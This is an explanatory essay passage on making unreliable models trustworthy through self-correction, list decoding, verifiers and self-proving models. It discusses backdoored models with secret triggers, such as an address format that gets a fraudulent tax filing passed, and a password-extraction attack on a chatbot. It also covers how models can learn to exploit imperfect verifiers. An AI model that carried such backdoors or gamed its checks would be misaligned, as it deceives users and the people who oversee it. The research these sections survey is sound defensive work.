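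For decades, experts found such rules by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) presents Bitween, a program that searches for them. Bitween runs an implementation of a function at related random points, such as x, r, x + r and x − r, and uses regression to look for a short equation that connects the outputs. It then tries to verify the equation formally. On a benchmark of 80 mathematical functions, Bitween found rules for 43. A second version, in which a language model proposes other points to query, found rules for 64.

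One of the functions is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which many neural networks use to turn a number into a value between 0 and 1. Erata and colleagues believe that theirs is the first known rule for it:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r))

The equation is easier to understand in terms of odds. Treated as a probability, σ(x) has odds of σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)), which equals e^x. So the odds at x are the odds at x + r divided by the odds at r. If σ(x + r) is 0.9 and σ(r) is 0.75, the odds at x + r are 9 and the odds at r are 3, so the odds at x are 3 and σ(x) is 0.75.

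Bitween extends self-correction to more functions, but only ones that mathematicians can already write down. The rule for the sigmoid can repair a faulty implementation of the sigmoid, but it can't correct the learned errors of a network that contains sigmoids. Applying the same search to a trained network would be risky because it looks for rules that fit the network's outputs, even if those outputs are wrong. For example, a network that had learned to compute 4x instead of 3x would fit the linear rule perfectly, and self-correction would return 4x on every input.

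### Trained networks and ordinary questions

Self-correction appears to be untested on trained networks, although suitable networks exist. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) trains small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add lists of numbers modulo q. It measures their average accuracy on a million uniformly random lists, which is the kind of accuracy the proof needs. The sum f(x) of a given list x equals f(x + r) − f(r) modulo q, where r is a uniformly random list added to x number by number. The network is queried on x + r and r, which are each uniformly random. If a network were right on 90% of lists, self-correction would make it reliable on all of them.

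Such an experiment would mostly confirm the proof, which applies to any program, including a neural network. It would also have little practical use, since forming x + r takes as many additions as the original problem. Products in a finite group are similar, since inserting a random element and its inverse between neighbouring factors disguises the factors without changing the product. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains small transformers on such products and uses a random self-reduction in a proof, but not to correct the networks' answers. A more informative test would use a task where the rule holds only approximately and the inputs are not uniform, because the theory gives no guarantee there.

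No random self-reduction is known for ordinary questions in language. One for contract law would have to turn a question into several others, each of which looks on its own like a random draw from all the questions on which the model is accurate. It would then have to calculate the original answer from the model's answers. With numbers, adding r hides x completely and subtracting f(r) restores the answer, but nobody has found operations that do this for legal questions. Splitting a question into smaller ones doesn't qualify, because the parts still concern the same contract, and a gap in the model's training data can affect all of them.

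Rephrasing the question cannot replace self-correction either, because it changes only the wording. It is more like randomised smoothing, and it leaves the model's mistakes about the subject in place.

The model may also be less accurate on a new phrasing. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes transformers that add numbers written as text. They could be highly accurate on the training format but close to random guessing when the problem appeared at a slightly different position or in an unfamiliar template. Training on varied positions and templates made them much more robust, so the risk depends on how varied the training text was.

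Rewording would work against a second kind of backdoor in the tax example. The supplier sells a secret way of writing an address, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", that makes the model pass a fraudulent filing. Converting every address to a standard form before it reaches the model would remove that trigger. It would not stop the backdoor based on the secret list, because the filing still comes from the same person.

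## Decoding a model that is right only slightly more often than chance

Program self-correction for a linear function combines two of the model's answers in each round, and is guaranteed to work only if the model is right on more than three quarters of inputs. A model that is right on 60% of inputs still contains a lot of information about the function, but extracting it requires a different method. List decoding returns a short list of candidates that includes the right function, and identifying which candidate is right then requires something other than the model.

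The simplest case is a linear function on bits, also called a parity function. A hidden string a of k bits marks certain positions, and f(x) is 1 if the bits of x at those positions have an odd sum and 0 if the sum is even. If a is 101 and x is 110, the marked bits of x are 1 and 0, so f(x) = 1. The outputs of a parity function on all 2^k inputs form a codeword of the Hadamard code, so any two different parity functions differ on exactly half of the inputs.

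### Why one answer is not always possible

Since the minimum distance is half the number of inputs, nearest-codeword decoding is certain to work only if fewer than a quarter of the outputs are wrong. A better code would not raise this limit much. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* (Trevisan, 2004) cites a bound by Plotkin which implies that the codewords of a large binary code can't all differ from each other in more than about half their positions.

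Suppose a model returns 1 only when the first two bits of the input are both 1. It agrees on three quarters of inputs with each of three parity functions: the one that reads only the first bit, the one that reads only the second, and the one that always returns 0. No one can tell from the model's answers which of the three its designer intended.

Two-query correction also fails here. To find out whether a marks the first position, it compares the model's answers at a random input r and at r with the first bit flipped. In this model, flipping the first bit changes the answer only when the second bit is 1, which is true for half of all inputs, so the comparison is no better than a random guess.

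A list decoder would return all three functions. This is useful only if the list stays short, and for parity functions it does. Let the model agree with a parity function on a share 1/2 + ε of inputs, so that ε is the margin over chance. Define the correlation between the two as the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they differ, which comes to 2ε. Two different parity functions have a correlation of zero, because they agree on exactly half of the inputs. Geometrically, the parity functions are perpendicular axes in a space of 2^k dimensions, and the model is a point at distance 1 from the origin. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the model's correlations with all the parity functions add up to 1. Each function that agrees with the model on at least 1/2 + ε of inputs contributes at least 4ε² to this sum, so there can be at most

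1 / (4ε²)

of them. For a model that is right on 60% of inputs, ε is 0.1 and the list has at most 25 entries, however long the inputs are. In the example with three candidates, ε is 1/4 and the bound is four. The fourth correlation is negative, because the model disagrees with the sum of the first two bits on three quarters of inputs.

### The Goldreich–Levin algorithm

The bound limits the number of candidates but doesn't provide a way to find them, and an exhaustive search with 100-bit inputs would have to check 2^100 parity functions. In 1989, Goldreich and Levin published an efficient method for finding the candidates, which Trevisan explains step by step.

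Their algorithm replaces one of the two answers in each comparison with a guess. Suppose a model g agrees with f on 60% of inputs, and the user wants f(z). For a random string r, linearity gives f(z) = f(r) + f(z + r), where all sums are again modulo 2. If the user knew f(r), then f(r) + g(z + r) would be right 60% of the time, because only one term comes from the model. A majority over about 85 independent choices of r would be right about 97% of the time. The user doesn't know the values of f(r), but each is a single bit, so in principle the user could try every combination. For 85 strings, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations, which is far too many to try.

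The algorithm therefore draws only ten random strings and adds them in every possible combination, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 strings. Because f is linear, guesses for its values on the ten original strings determine its values on all the others. For example, if the guesses are f(r₁) = 1 and f(r₂) = 0, then f(r₁ + r₂) must be 1. There are only 1,024 possible sets of ten guesses, one of which is correct.

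The 1,023 strings are not fully independent, since some are sums of others. But any two of them are independent of each other, and this pairwise independence is enough to control the vote. The variance of a sum of pairwise independent votes is still the sum of their variances, so Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that the majority is wrong by

(1/4 − ε²) / (1,023 × ε²)

or about 2.3%. The vote needs twelve times as many strings as full independence would, but vastly fewer guesses.

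With the right guess, the majority vote defines a new function that, for at least 80% of draws of the ten strings, agrees with f on more than 7/8 of inputs. This is above the three-quarters limit, so two-query correction can now find each bit of a. The user repeats the procedure for all 1,024 guesses, estimates on random inputs how often each candidate agrees with the model, and discards those that agree on clearly less than 60%. Repeating the whole process a few times with fresh strings makes it unlikely that the right function is missing from the candidates.

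The guesses can all use the same answers from the model, because they differ only in what the user adds to those answers. *Query complexity lower bounds for local list-decoding and hard-core predicates* (2024) puts the number of queries on the order of k/ε², so halving the margin over chance, ε, quadruples the number.

The proof holds wherever the model's errors fall, even if an attacker chose them. It requires independence between the strings that the user draws, but it doesn't require the errors to be independent.

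### Choosing from the list

Goldreich and Levin developed the algorithm for cryptography, where candidate answers can be checked exactly. A one-way function F is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a program sees F(x) and a random string r, and predicts the parity of the bits of x that r marks. If it is right for 60% of the possible strings r, the algorithm produces a short list containing x. The user computes F for each candidate and keeps the one that gives F(x). Since reversing F is supposed to be hard, no efficient program can predict these parities much better than chance.

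For a learned model, a few correctly labelled examples can identify the right candidate. Any wrong candidate differs from the right one on half of all inputs, so it matches m random examples with probability 2^(−m). With twelve examples, there is less than a 1% chance that any of 24 wrong candidates matches them all. Learning a parity function on k-bit inputs from examples alone takes at least about k examples, so for long inputs even a poor model can save a lot of labelling.

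The saving in computation can be larger still. Finding a parity function from random examples seems extremely hard if some of the labels are wrong, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that cryptographers widely assume it is infeasible. The problem becomes easy if the learner can choose the inputs.

### Cleaning a whole model

Goldwasser and colleagues use this advantage to remove backdoors from an entire model, a process they call global mitigation. It produces a new model that needs no further queries to the old one, whereas their method for linear functions over real numbers cleans one answer at a time.

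The method applies to functions on n bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parity functions, and the weights, called Fourier coefficients, are the correlations defined above. The method assumes that the inputs are uniformly random and that the true labels are close to a function whose coefficients are all either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the bits satisfy the second condition. For example, τ is 1/2 for the function that returns 1 when two particular bits are both 1.

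The defender runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model to find the parity functions with large coefficients, then estimates each coefficient from fresh labelled examples. The new model is the sum of these parity functions, weighted by the estimates. The suspect model supplies only the list of parity functions, which an attacker can't change without making the model noticeably inaccurate. If the true labels and the suspect model are both within a mean squared error of (τ/6)² of what they should match, each coefficient of the suspect model is off by at most τ/3. Coefficients that should be at least τ are then at least 2τ/3, and those that should be zero are at most τ/3, so a cut-off at τ/2 separates them.

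Any two sufficiently accurate models lead to almost exactly the same probability distribution over cleaned models. This guarantee is stronger than that of the basic linear method, where a supplier could still move a label within a small margin.

The suspect model must be very accurate overall, although it may agree with each parity function in the list only slightly more often than chance. With yes-or-no labels, its error rate can be at most (τ/12)², which is about 0.17% for τ = 1/2. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that their approach can't tolerate much more error, because if the permitted squared error were τ², an attacker could choose which of two components of size τ to delete from the model.

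The method's running time compares well with that of learning from scratch, at least in theory. For decision trees of depth log₂ n, the coefficients are at least 2/n, and the method runs in time polynomial in n. The standard way of learning such functions from random examples takes time of order n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. With n = 1,024, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰. But τ is then about 0.002, so the supplied model can be wrong on at most one input in 38 million. To confirm this, the model would have to make no errors on over 100 million labelled examples. The method is more practical for functions that depend on two or three bits, but those are also much easier to learn from scratch.

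### Reading a secret from a half-trained transformer

Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *SALSA*, applied a similar idea to a real neural network. Their target was Learning With Errors, a problem that underlies several encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers. A secret list s contains n numbers. The attacker sees many random lists a, each with a value

b = a·s + error (modulo q)

where a·s multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the error is a small random number. The attacker has to find s. Without the modulus, ordinary linear regression would solve the problem.

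Wenger and colleagues trained transformers to predict b from a. In preliminary tests without the added error, they could train accurate models only when the secret had at most eight entries, even if every entry was zero or one. They therefore stopped trying to learn the function fully and looked for ways to read the secret from a partly trained model.

One way to find the i-th entry of the secret is to query the model on a list with a large number K in position i and zeros everywhere else. The answer should be small if the entry is 0 and large if it is 1. The other way is to take a known pair a and b and add a random number to the i-th entry of a. If the secret has a 0 there, the right answer doesn't change, so the model's prediction should still tend to be close to b. This resembles the Goldreich–Levin step that takes only one of two values from the model, except that here the other value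 comes from the data instead of a guess.

The second test can start when 30% of the model's predictions fall within a tenth of q of the right value, compared with 20% for random guessing. Recovery usually succeeded within one or two rounds of training after the model started to improve. The first test alone accounted for 55% of recoveries, the second alone for 18%, and both worked at once in the remaining 27%. The first test's high share is a little surprising, because its inputs look nothing like the training data, and good average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model will be accurate on them.

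Each attempt gives ten or eleven candidate secrets, which are easy to check by computing b − a·s for each candidate s. The right candidate leaves only the original errors, which have a standard deviation of 3 in these experiments. A wrong candidate gives values spread almost evenly modulo 251, with a standard deviation of about 72.5.

| Entries in the secret | Ones in the secret | Training examples | Hours |
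|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2 million | 1.2 |
| 50 | 3 | 5 million | 4.7 |
| 50 | 4 | 53 million | 49.9 |
| 128 | 3 | 5 million | 46.0 |

Adding one more 1 to the secret increased the difficulty of recovery much more than making the secret longer did. Wenger and colleagues suspected this was because sums exceeded q and wrapped around. When they restricted the entries of a so that sums wrapped around less often, they could recover secrets of length 50 with about 30% ones, compared with 8% before.

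An ordinary computer could have found these secrets quickly by checking all 341,376 ways to place three ones among 128 positions. Real systems are much larger. One scheme that Wenger and colleagues cite uses a secret with 32,768 entries, 64 of them nonzero. They don't claim that their attack is faster than existing ones or that it can break real systems. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can reveal a function's hidden parameters long before it computes the function well.

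Later versions also changed the training data and how the secret is read. According to *NoMod* (2025), SALSA PICANTE first transforms the samples with techniques from conventional attacks, producing much more training data and making it feasible to recover longer secrets. It also reads secret bits from the transformer's attention maps, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the output. Combining this method with the two earlier tests was more accurate than using any one of the three alone. SALSA VERDE improved the preprocessing and extended the attack to more kinds of secrets. Reading attention maps requires access to the model's internals, while the original tests need only its outputs.

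### Noisy predictions for a hard problem

Weak predictions can also help when the right answer is the solution to an optimisation problem. In Max-Cut, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Goemans and Williamson's efficient algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of these links. In *Max-Cut with ε-Accurate Predictions*, Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2024) suppose that a model predicts each point's group in an optimal division and is right with probability 1/2 + ε.

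Following the predictions directly works badly. At 60% accuracy, a link that should run between the groups does so only 52% of the time. Combining the predictions for all of a point's neighbours works better. Suppose a point has 1,000 neighbours, of which 700 belong in group A and 300 in group B. The model will place about 540 in A and 460 in B. Dividing the difference of 80 by 2ε, or 0.2, gives an estimate of 400, which matches the true difference, with a standard deviation of about 155. The point therefore probably belongs in B, opposite most of its neighbours. Cohen-Addad and colleagues then use a linear program to look for a division that stays close to these estimates and puts as many links as possible between the groups.

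This requires points with at least on the order of 1/ε² neighbours. When points have fewer neighbours, an existing algorithm already does slightly better than 87.8% without predictions. Combining the two methods raises the guaranteed ratio by order ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1, ε⁴ is only 0.0001, so the result matters mainly because it shows that an improvement is possible.

Knowing which predictions are reliable would help far more. A prediction that is right 60% of the time is equivalent to one that is the true group 20% of the time and a coin toss otherwise. If the model marked the coin tosses, they would become erasures, and another algorithm by Cohen-Addad and colleagues would guarantee about 90.9%.

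The neighbour estimate relies on the errors being pairwise independent, so that the predictions for any two points are both right with probability (1/2 + ε)². The proof also assumes that ε is the same for every point. If the predictions for neighbours in the same group were right or wrong together in batches of 100, the standard deviation in the example would rise from 155 to about 1,550, which is too large for the estimate of 400 to be useful. Goldreich and Levin's algorithm also requires pairwise independence, but creates it by drawing random strings. Here the model's own errors have to be pairwise independent, and a trained network that misjudges one point may well misjudge similar points nearby.

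*Improved Approximations for Hard Graph Problems using Predictions* (2025) increases the gain from order ε⁴ to order ε², but under an even stronger assumption. Every link supplies its own prediction for both of its ends, and all these predictions must be independent. A point with 100 links thus gets 100 independent predictions of its group, which a single model is unlikely to provide. *Learning-Augmented Streaming Algorithms for Approximating MAX-CUT* (2024) also assumes independent errors. Its algorithm estimates the size of the best cut as the links arrive in a stream.

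For networks with many links, *Parsimonious Learning-Augmented Approximations for Dense Instances of NP-hard Problems* (2024) gives a guarantee that depends only on the total prediction error in a sample of points. It requires no assumptions about how the errors are distributed, but it beats the Goemans–Williamson method's 87.8% only if the predictions are wrong for less than about 1.5% of the sampled points. The algorithm also runs the Goemans–Williamson method, so poor predictions can't reduce the guaranteed ratio below 87.8%.

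### Errors with a structure of their own

These methods all need the correct answers to obey a known algebraic or combinatorial structure that the errors do not share. For example, a model that answered at random on 20-bit inputs would agree with each parity function on very nearly half of them, and the chance that any of the roughly one million parity functions would reach 60% agreement is negligible. Random errors therefore don't add wrong candidates to the list. A wrong candidate appears only if the errors share the structure, meaning that the model's answers partly follow the wrong parity function.

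A trained network could easily make such errors. Suppose its training data led it to rely on the wrong bits, so that it agrees with a wrong parity function on 90% of inputs and with the right one on 60%. Nearest-codeword decoding would return the wrong function. List decoding would return both, and a few correctly labeled inputs would show which is right. But if the network agreed with the right function on exactly half of the inputs, its correlation with that function would be zero, and list decoding could not find it.

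Most questions that people ask language models don't meet even the first requirement for decoding, which is that the correct answers have a known structure. A decoder would therefore have no list of candidates to search.

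## Checking answers and keeping those that pass

Generate-and-check requires only a way to recognise a correct answer, even if correct answers follow no known structure. The user samples an answer, runs a verifier on it, and keeps it if it passes or samples again if it fails.

Checking answers can work where voting fails, because the correct answer only has to appear among the samples, even if it isn't the most common. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. A vote would pick that wrong answer. With a verifier that makes no mistakes, the user finds the correct answer after 20 samples on average, and within 60 samples about 95% of the time.

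Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, studied questions that most agents in a group got wrong but at least one got right. Voting gets all of these wrong by definition. A language model trained to compare the agents' reasoning at the points where it diverged recovered 65% of them on GSM8K and 82% on a set of competition problems. These figures overstate the method's overall benefit because they leave out the questions on which overruling the majority does harm. Across all questions in four benchmarks, the method scored an average of 3.2 percentage points higher than voting, while an ordinary language-model judge did slightly worse than voting.

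### The odds rule

Suppose a fresh answer is correct with probability p. Let β be the verifier's true-acceptance rate, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and α its false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. On each attempt, the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability pβ and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)α. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

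odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × β/α

Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds by β/α, a rule that Aksu calls the verification odds law.

If a model is right 20% of the time, 1,000 answers include 200 correct and 800 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones keeps 180 of the correct answers and 80 of the wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are correct. If a second verifier with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first's, checks these 260 answers, it keeps 162 correct and 8 wrong ones, so 95% are correct. The user needs about four samples per accepted answer with one check and about six with two.

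Voting on a yes-or-no question needs a model that is right more than half the time, while checking needs only a verifier for which β is greater than α. Even when both work, checking with a good verifier can take far fewer calls. In Aksu's example, a model is right 55% of the time, and each check an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is correct by four. Five independent checks bring the error rate below 0.1% and take a few dozen calls, including the repeated attempts. Aksu estimates from a cautious bound that voting would need about 1,400 samples, though around 950 would be enough.

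### Checks with the same blind spot

The second check helped so much only because its errors were independent of the first one's. Suppose instead that every verifier accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, and that the verifiers err independently on the rest. Each verifier still accepts 10% of wrong answers overall, so after one check 69% of the accepted answers are correct, as before. After two checks, 162 correct and 42 wrong answers remain, so only 79% are correct. A third check lowers this to 78%, because it rejects a tenth of the remaining correct answers but almost none of the remaining wrong ones.

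If a share b of wrong answers lies in the blind spot, checking can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1/b, no matter how many checks are used. In this example the limit is 20, so at most 83% of accepted answers can be correct. Aksu proves more generally that verifiers that all rely on the same evidence can't produce a more reliable decision than the best decision that evidence allows.

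In the nine-worker example from Krishnamaneni and Kurni, where all the workers rely on flawed evidence in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases. Replacing the majority vote with a verifier's verdict reduces the error rate to 2%, which is the verifier's own error rate. But if the flawed evidence always misleads the verifier too, the error rate rises to 11.80%.

Shared evidence also affects which answers are worth checking. When the shared evidence makes each worker wrong 80% of the time, a user who can check only about a quarter of cases should check the close votes. This leaves an error of 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for random checks. When it makes each worker wrong 90% of the time, checking the close votes leaves an error of 9.98%, worse than the 9.41% for random checks. The best policy is then to start with the unanimous votes, which leaves an error of 6.73%.

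According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), letting several judges vote on an answer increases false acceptances whenever each judge is more likely than not to make the same mistake.

### Proof checkers, tests and judges

The strongest verifiers are formal proof checkers such as Lean, which test every step of a proof written in a formal language. Their false-acceptance rate α is essentially zero, though someone must still check that the formal statement expresses the intended question. When α = 0, wrongly rejecting correct answers only increases the number of samples needed, unless the checker rejects every correct answer. When α is above zero, false rejections also make an accepted answer less likely to be correct, because fewer correct answers pass while the number of wrong ones that pass stays the same.

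Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They miss bugs that those inputs don't trigger, and they can reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) examined 122 programming-contest problems that came with supposedly correct Python solutions. On 35 of them, the tests rejected at least one of these solutions, in some cases because the problem allowed several outputs and the tests accepted only one. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, 11.3% of problems had tests that could give different results for the same program.

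Learned judges include reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, and language models asked for a verdict. They can assess almost anything, including essays and legal advice, but their errors come from training and may match those of the model they check.

### Thousands of samples

Brown and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling could improve the results of 2024 models. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts from DeepSeek-Coder solved more issues than one attempt from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price. The small terminal-using model described at the start shows that the effect persists in 2026.

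Drawing more samples helps only if the model has some chance of producing a correct answer. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of contest problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, but Pythia, an older family of models, solved none with 10,000.

The results also depend on the verifier. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems with no automatic checker, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the correct final answer at least once on 82.9% of problems in 100 samples and on 98.44% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to select these answers using majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model. The best accuracy among these methods rose only from 40.50% with 100 samples to 41.41% with 10,000. On more than half of the problems, the 10,000 samples included a correct answer that the best method failed to select.

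The software results also make checking look better than it is in practice, because the same tests selected and graded the solutions. A program with a bug that the tests missed counted as a success.

### Wrong programs that pass their tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled programs for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, until one passed the original tests. They then graded that program with a much larger set of hidden tests. They did the same with MBPP, a similar benchmark.

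Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of these models, even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. This limit follows from the odds rule, because drawing more samples raises the chance that some answer passes but doesn't change the odds that a passing answer is correct.

More attempts can make the results worse because p, the chance that an attempt is correct, differs between inputs. Suppose tests accept every correct program and 2% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time on a problem, 98% of accepted programs are correct, and one usually turns up within a few attempts. If it is right 1% of the time, only 34% are correct, and if it is never right, none are. The problems still without an accepted program after many attempts are mostly ones the model rarely or never gets right, so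 further sampling increasingly turns a visible failure into a wrong program that passes the tests.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. If a correct program has a value of 1 and an incorrect one has a value of −C, accepting a program is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above C/(1 + C), which is 80% for C = 4. Stroebl and colleagues tried values of C from 0 to 8 and found that the best maximum number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. For weak models and high values of C, the best maximum was sometimes zero.

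Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit. People wrote the tests used in the experiment, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open what happens when language models write them.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, which looks like the opposite result. Both can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong answers pass. If all correct answers pass, 71% of the weak model's accepted answers are correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's. The strong model does better because it makes far fewer errors, although a larger share of them pass. Because that share can change with the model, a user who switches to a better model should measure the verifier's error rates again.

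### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to supply evidence that a fixed verifier can check. Their method uses an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover. The verifier is an ordinary program that people have written and analysed.

The verifier must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can always get a correct answer accepted. Soundness means that for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can get the answer accepted with probability above a small number s, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's code.

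A self-proving model gives an answer and tries to prove it to a verifier, which accepts with probability at least v, averaged over inputs. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model is right with probability at least v − s. Because v is an average, the model may fail to prove its answer on a particular input. But the limit s holds for every input and every model, including one with a hidden backdoor.

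If s is too large, the verifier can repeat the exchange with fresh random questions. With s = 1/2, a wrong answer passes all 20 of 20 rounds with probability less than one in a million. As in program self-correction, the independence comes from the user's random choices, so it doesn't matter how the model's errors are related.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the proof is the pair of numbers 1 and −1. The verifier computes

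1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

and checks that 53 divides both inputs. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides the left side, so none can be larger than 53. No pair of numbers can prove a wrong answer, which makes s zero.

The models were small transformers with 6.3 million weights, trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate answers and proofs that the verifier has accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This requires a model that already succeeds sometimes. Annotated transcript learning adds intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding greatest common divisors.

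| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The reinforcement learning run took more than a month on one graphics processor, while runs with annotations took about 75 minutes. The models trained with annotations also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps of Euclid's algorithm than their training examples showed.

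Training for proofs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but it lets the user know that any answer with a valid proof is right. When the proof fails, the user must do without an answer or try again. With plain transcript learning, the proof failed on nearly 40% of inputs, although the answer itself was almost always right.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to write proofs, but it doesn't test the interactive part of the theory, because the verifier sent no queries. Each task also needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model. In principle, interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Contract law is not such a problem, because no program defines which answers are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that the classical guarantee assumes the verifier carries out every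 check exactly, but a person reviewing an answer can make mistakes.

### Several checkers and another attempt

Where no exact verifier exists, a user can rely on several learned checkers. A generator proposes an answer, n copies of a checker each judge it separately, and the system releases it if at least k approve. Otherwise the generator proposes another. Watts and Sokol (2026) call this method repeated checking with regeneration in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*.

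They tried it on two deliberately difficult prompts. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly 62% of the time. In the second, an attacker got a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 to reveal a password in 22% of trials. With six checkers, the share of bad responses among those released fell to 15.6% for the first prompt and 3.2% for the second. On the mathematics problem, each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

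Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals out of six. However, their formula produces the failure rates they predicted from average approval rates, 15.5% and 2.2%, only with a threshold of three. With a threshold of four, it gives 3.7% and 0.4%.

The password test shows why average approval rates can mislead. Checkers approved unsafe responses 18% of the time on average. If this rate applied to every unsafe response, about 8% would get three approvals out of six. In the experiment, 32 of 168 did, or 19%. Some of this difference may be chance, since the average came from only 11 unsafe responses, but such a difference is expected if checkers are much more likely to approve some unsafe responses than others. Asking the same checker again averages out its random variation but doesn't remove this tendency.

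Watts and Sokol also offer a better estimate that uses a separate approval rate for each sampled response. From it, they project that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 109 times the resources of an unchecked answer in the mathematics task and 160 times in the password task. These projections go far beyond the data. The method can reach an arbitrarily low failure rate only if some good response has a higher approval rate than every bad one, which Watts and Sokol acknowledge nobody can fully guarantee. The samples contained 100 responses for one task and 50 for the other, so by the 3/n rule, they could be missing a type of bad response that makes up 3% or 6% of the output, respectively.

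### Selecting too hard

If the condition fails, stricter checking eventually makes the results worse. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and each checker approves these 90% of the time. Nearly all the other answers contain ordinary mistakes, and each checker approves these 20% of the time. But one answer in a thousand contains a mistake that each checker approves 99% of the time, such as a confident citation of a court case that doesn't exist. The system releases an answer only if every checker approves it.

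| Checkers | Wrong answers among those released |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 19% |
| 100 | 96% |

The first few checks remove the ordinary mistakes. After that, each check removes a tenth of the correct answers but only a hundredth of the wrong answers that the checker tends to pass, until these outnumber the correct ones. This happens without any change or deception by the model, because the later checks select for passing the checker, not for being correct.

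The same thing can happen when a user picks the highest-scoring of many answers. A reward model's score reflects both the quality of the answer and the model's error, so with thousands of candidates, the top score may go to the answer with the largest error in its favour. This may partly explain why selection by reward model stopped improving in Brown and colleagues' experiment, though they didn't test this.

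Training can worsen the problem by teaching the model to produce more wrong answers that pass the check. Amit and colleagues note that a version of their reinforcement learning method is now widely used for language models. A model can earn the reward only by being right if the verifier is sound, but Stroebl and colleagues warn that it may learn to exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect verifier.

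To find the point at which stricter selection starts to do harm, the user has to grade a sample of the released answers at each level of strictness, with a method other than the checker. The acceptance rate can't show this point because it falls steadily throughout. Once the error rate stops falling, a check based on different evidence, such as looking up the court case, will help more than running the same checker again.

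## Asking a model to revise its own answer

A user without a separate checker can still ask the model to revise its answer. In unaided self-revision, the model gets only a general request to find and correct its mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction. Revising after a failed unit test, a search result or an editor's comment is different, because each gives the model information it didn't have when it first answered.

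Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place. One possible reason is that some mistakes are easier to notice than to avoid. For example, multiplying two numbers is much easier than factorising their product, so a model that has written a wrong factorisation may discover the mistake by multiplying the factors.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

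Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, c the probability that a revision repairs a wrong answer, and d the probability that it spoils a right one. After one revision, accuracy is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a = 0.8, c = 0.2 and d = 0.1. Out of 100 answers, the revision repairs 4 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy falls to 76%. A second round lowers it to about 73% and a third to 71%. With more rounds it approaches

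c / (c + d)

which is 67% here. At that level, repairs and spoiled answers balance. Revision raises accuracy only if the model starts below it, which is the same as requiring

c/d > a/(1 − a)

For a model that is right 80% of the time, c must be more than four times d, and for one that is right 95% of the time, c must be more than nineteen times d.

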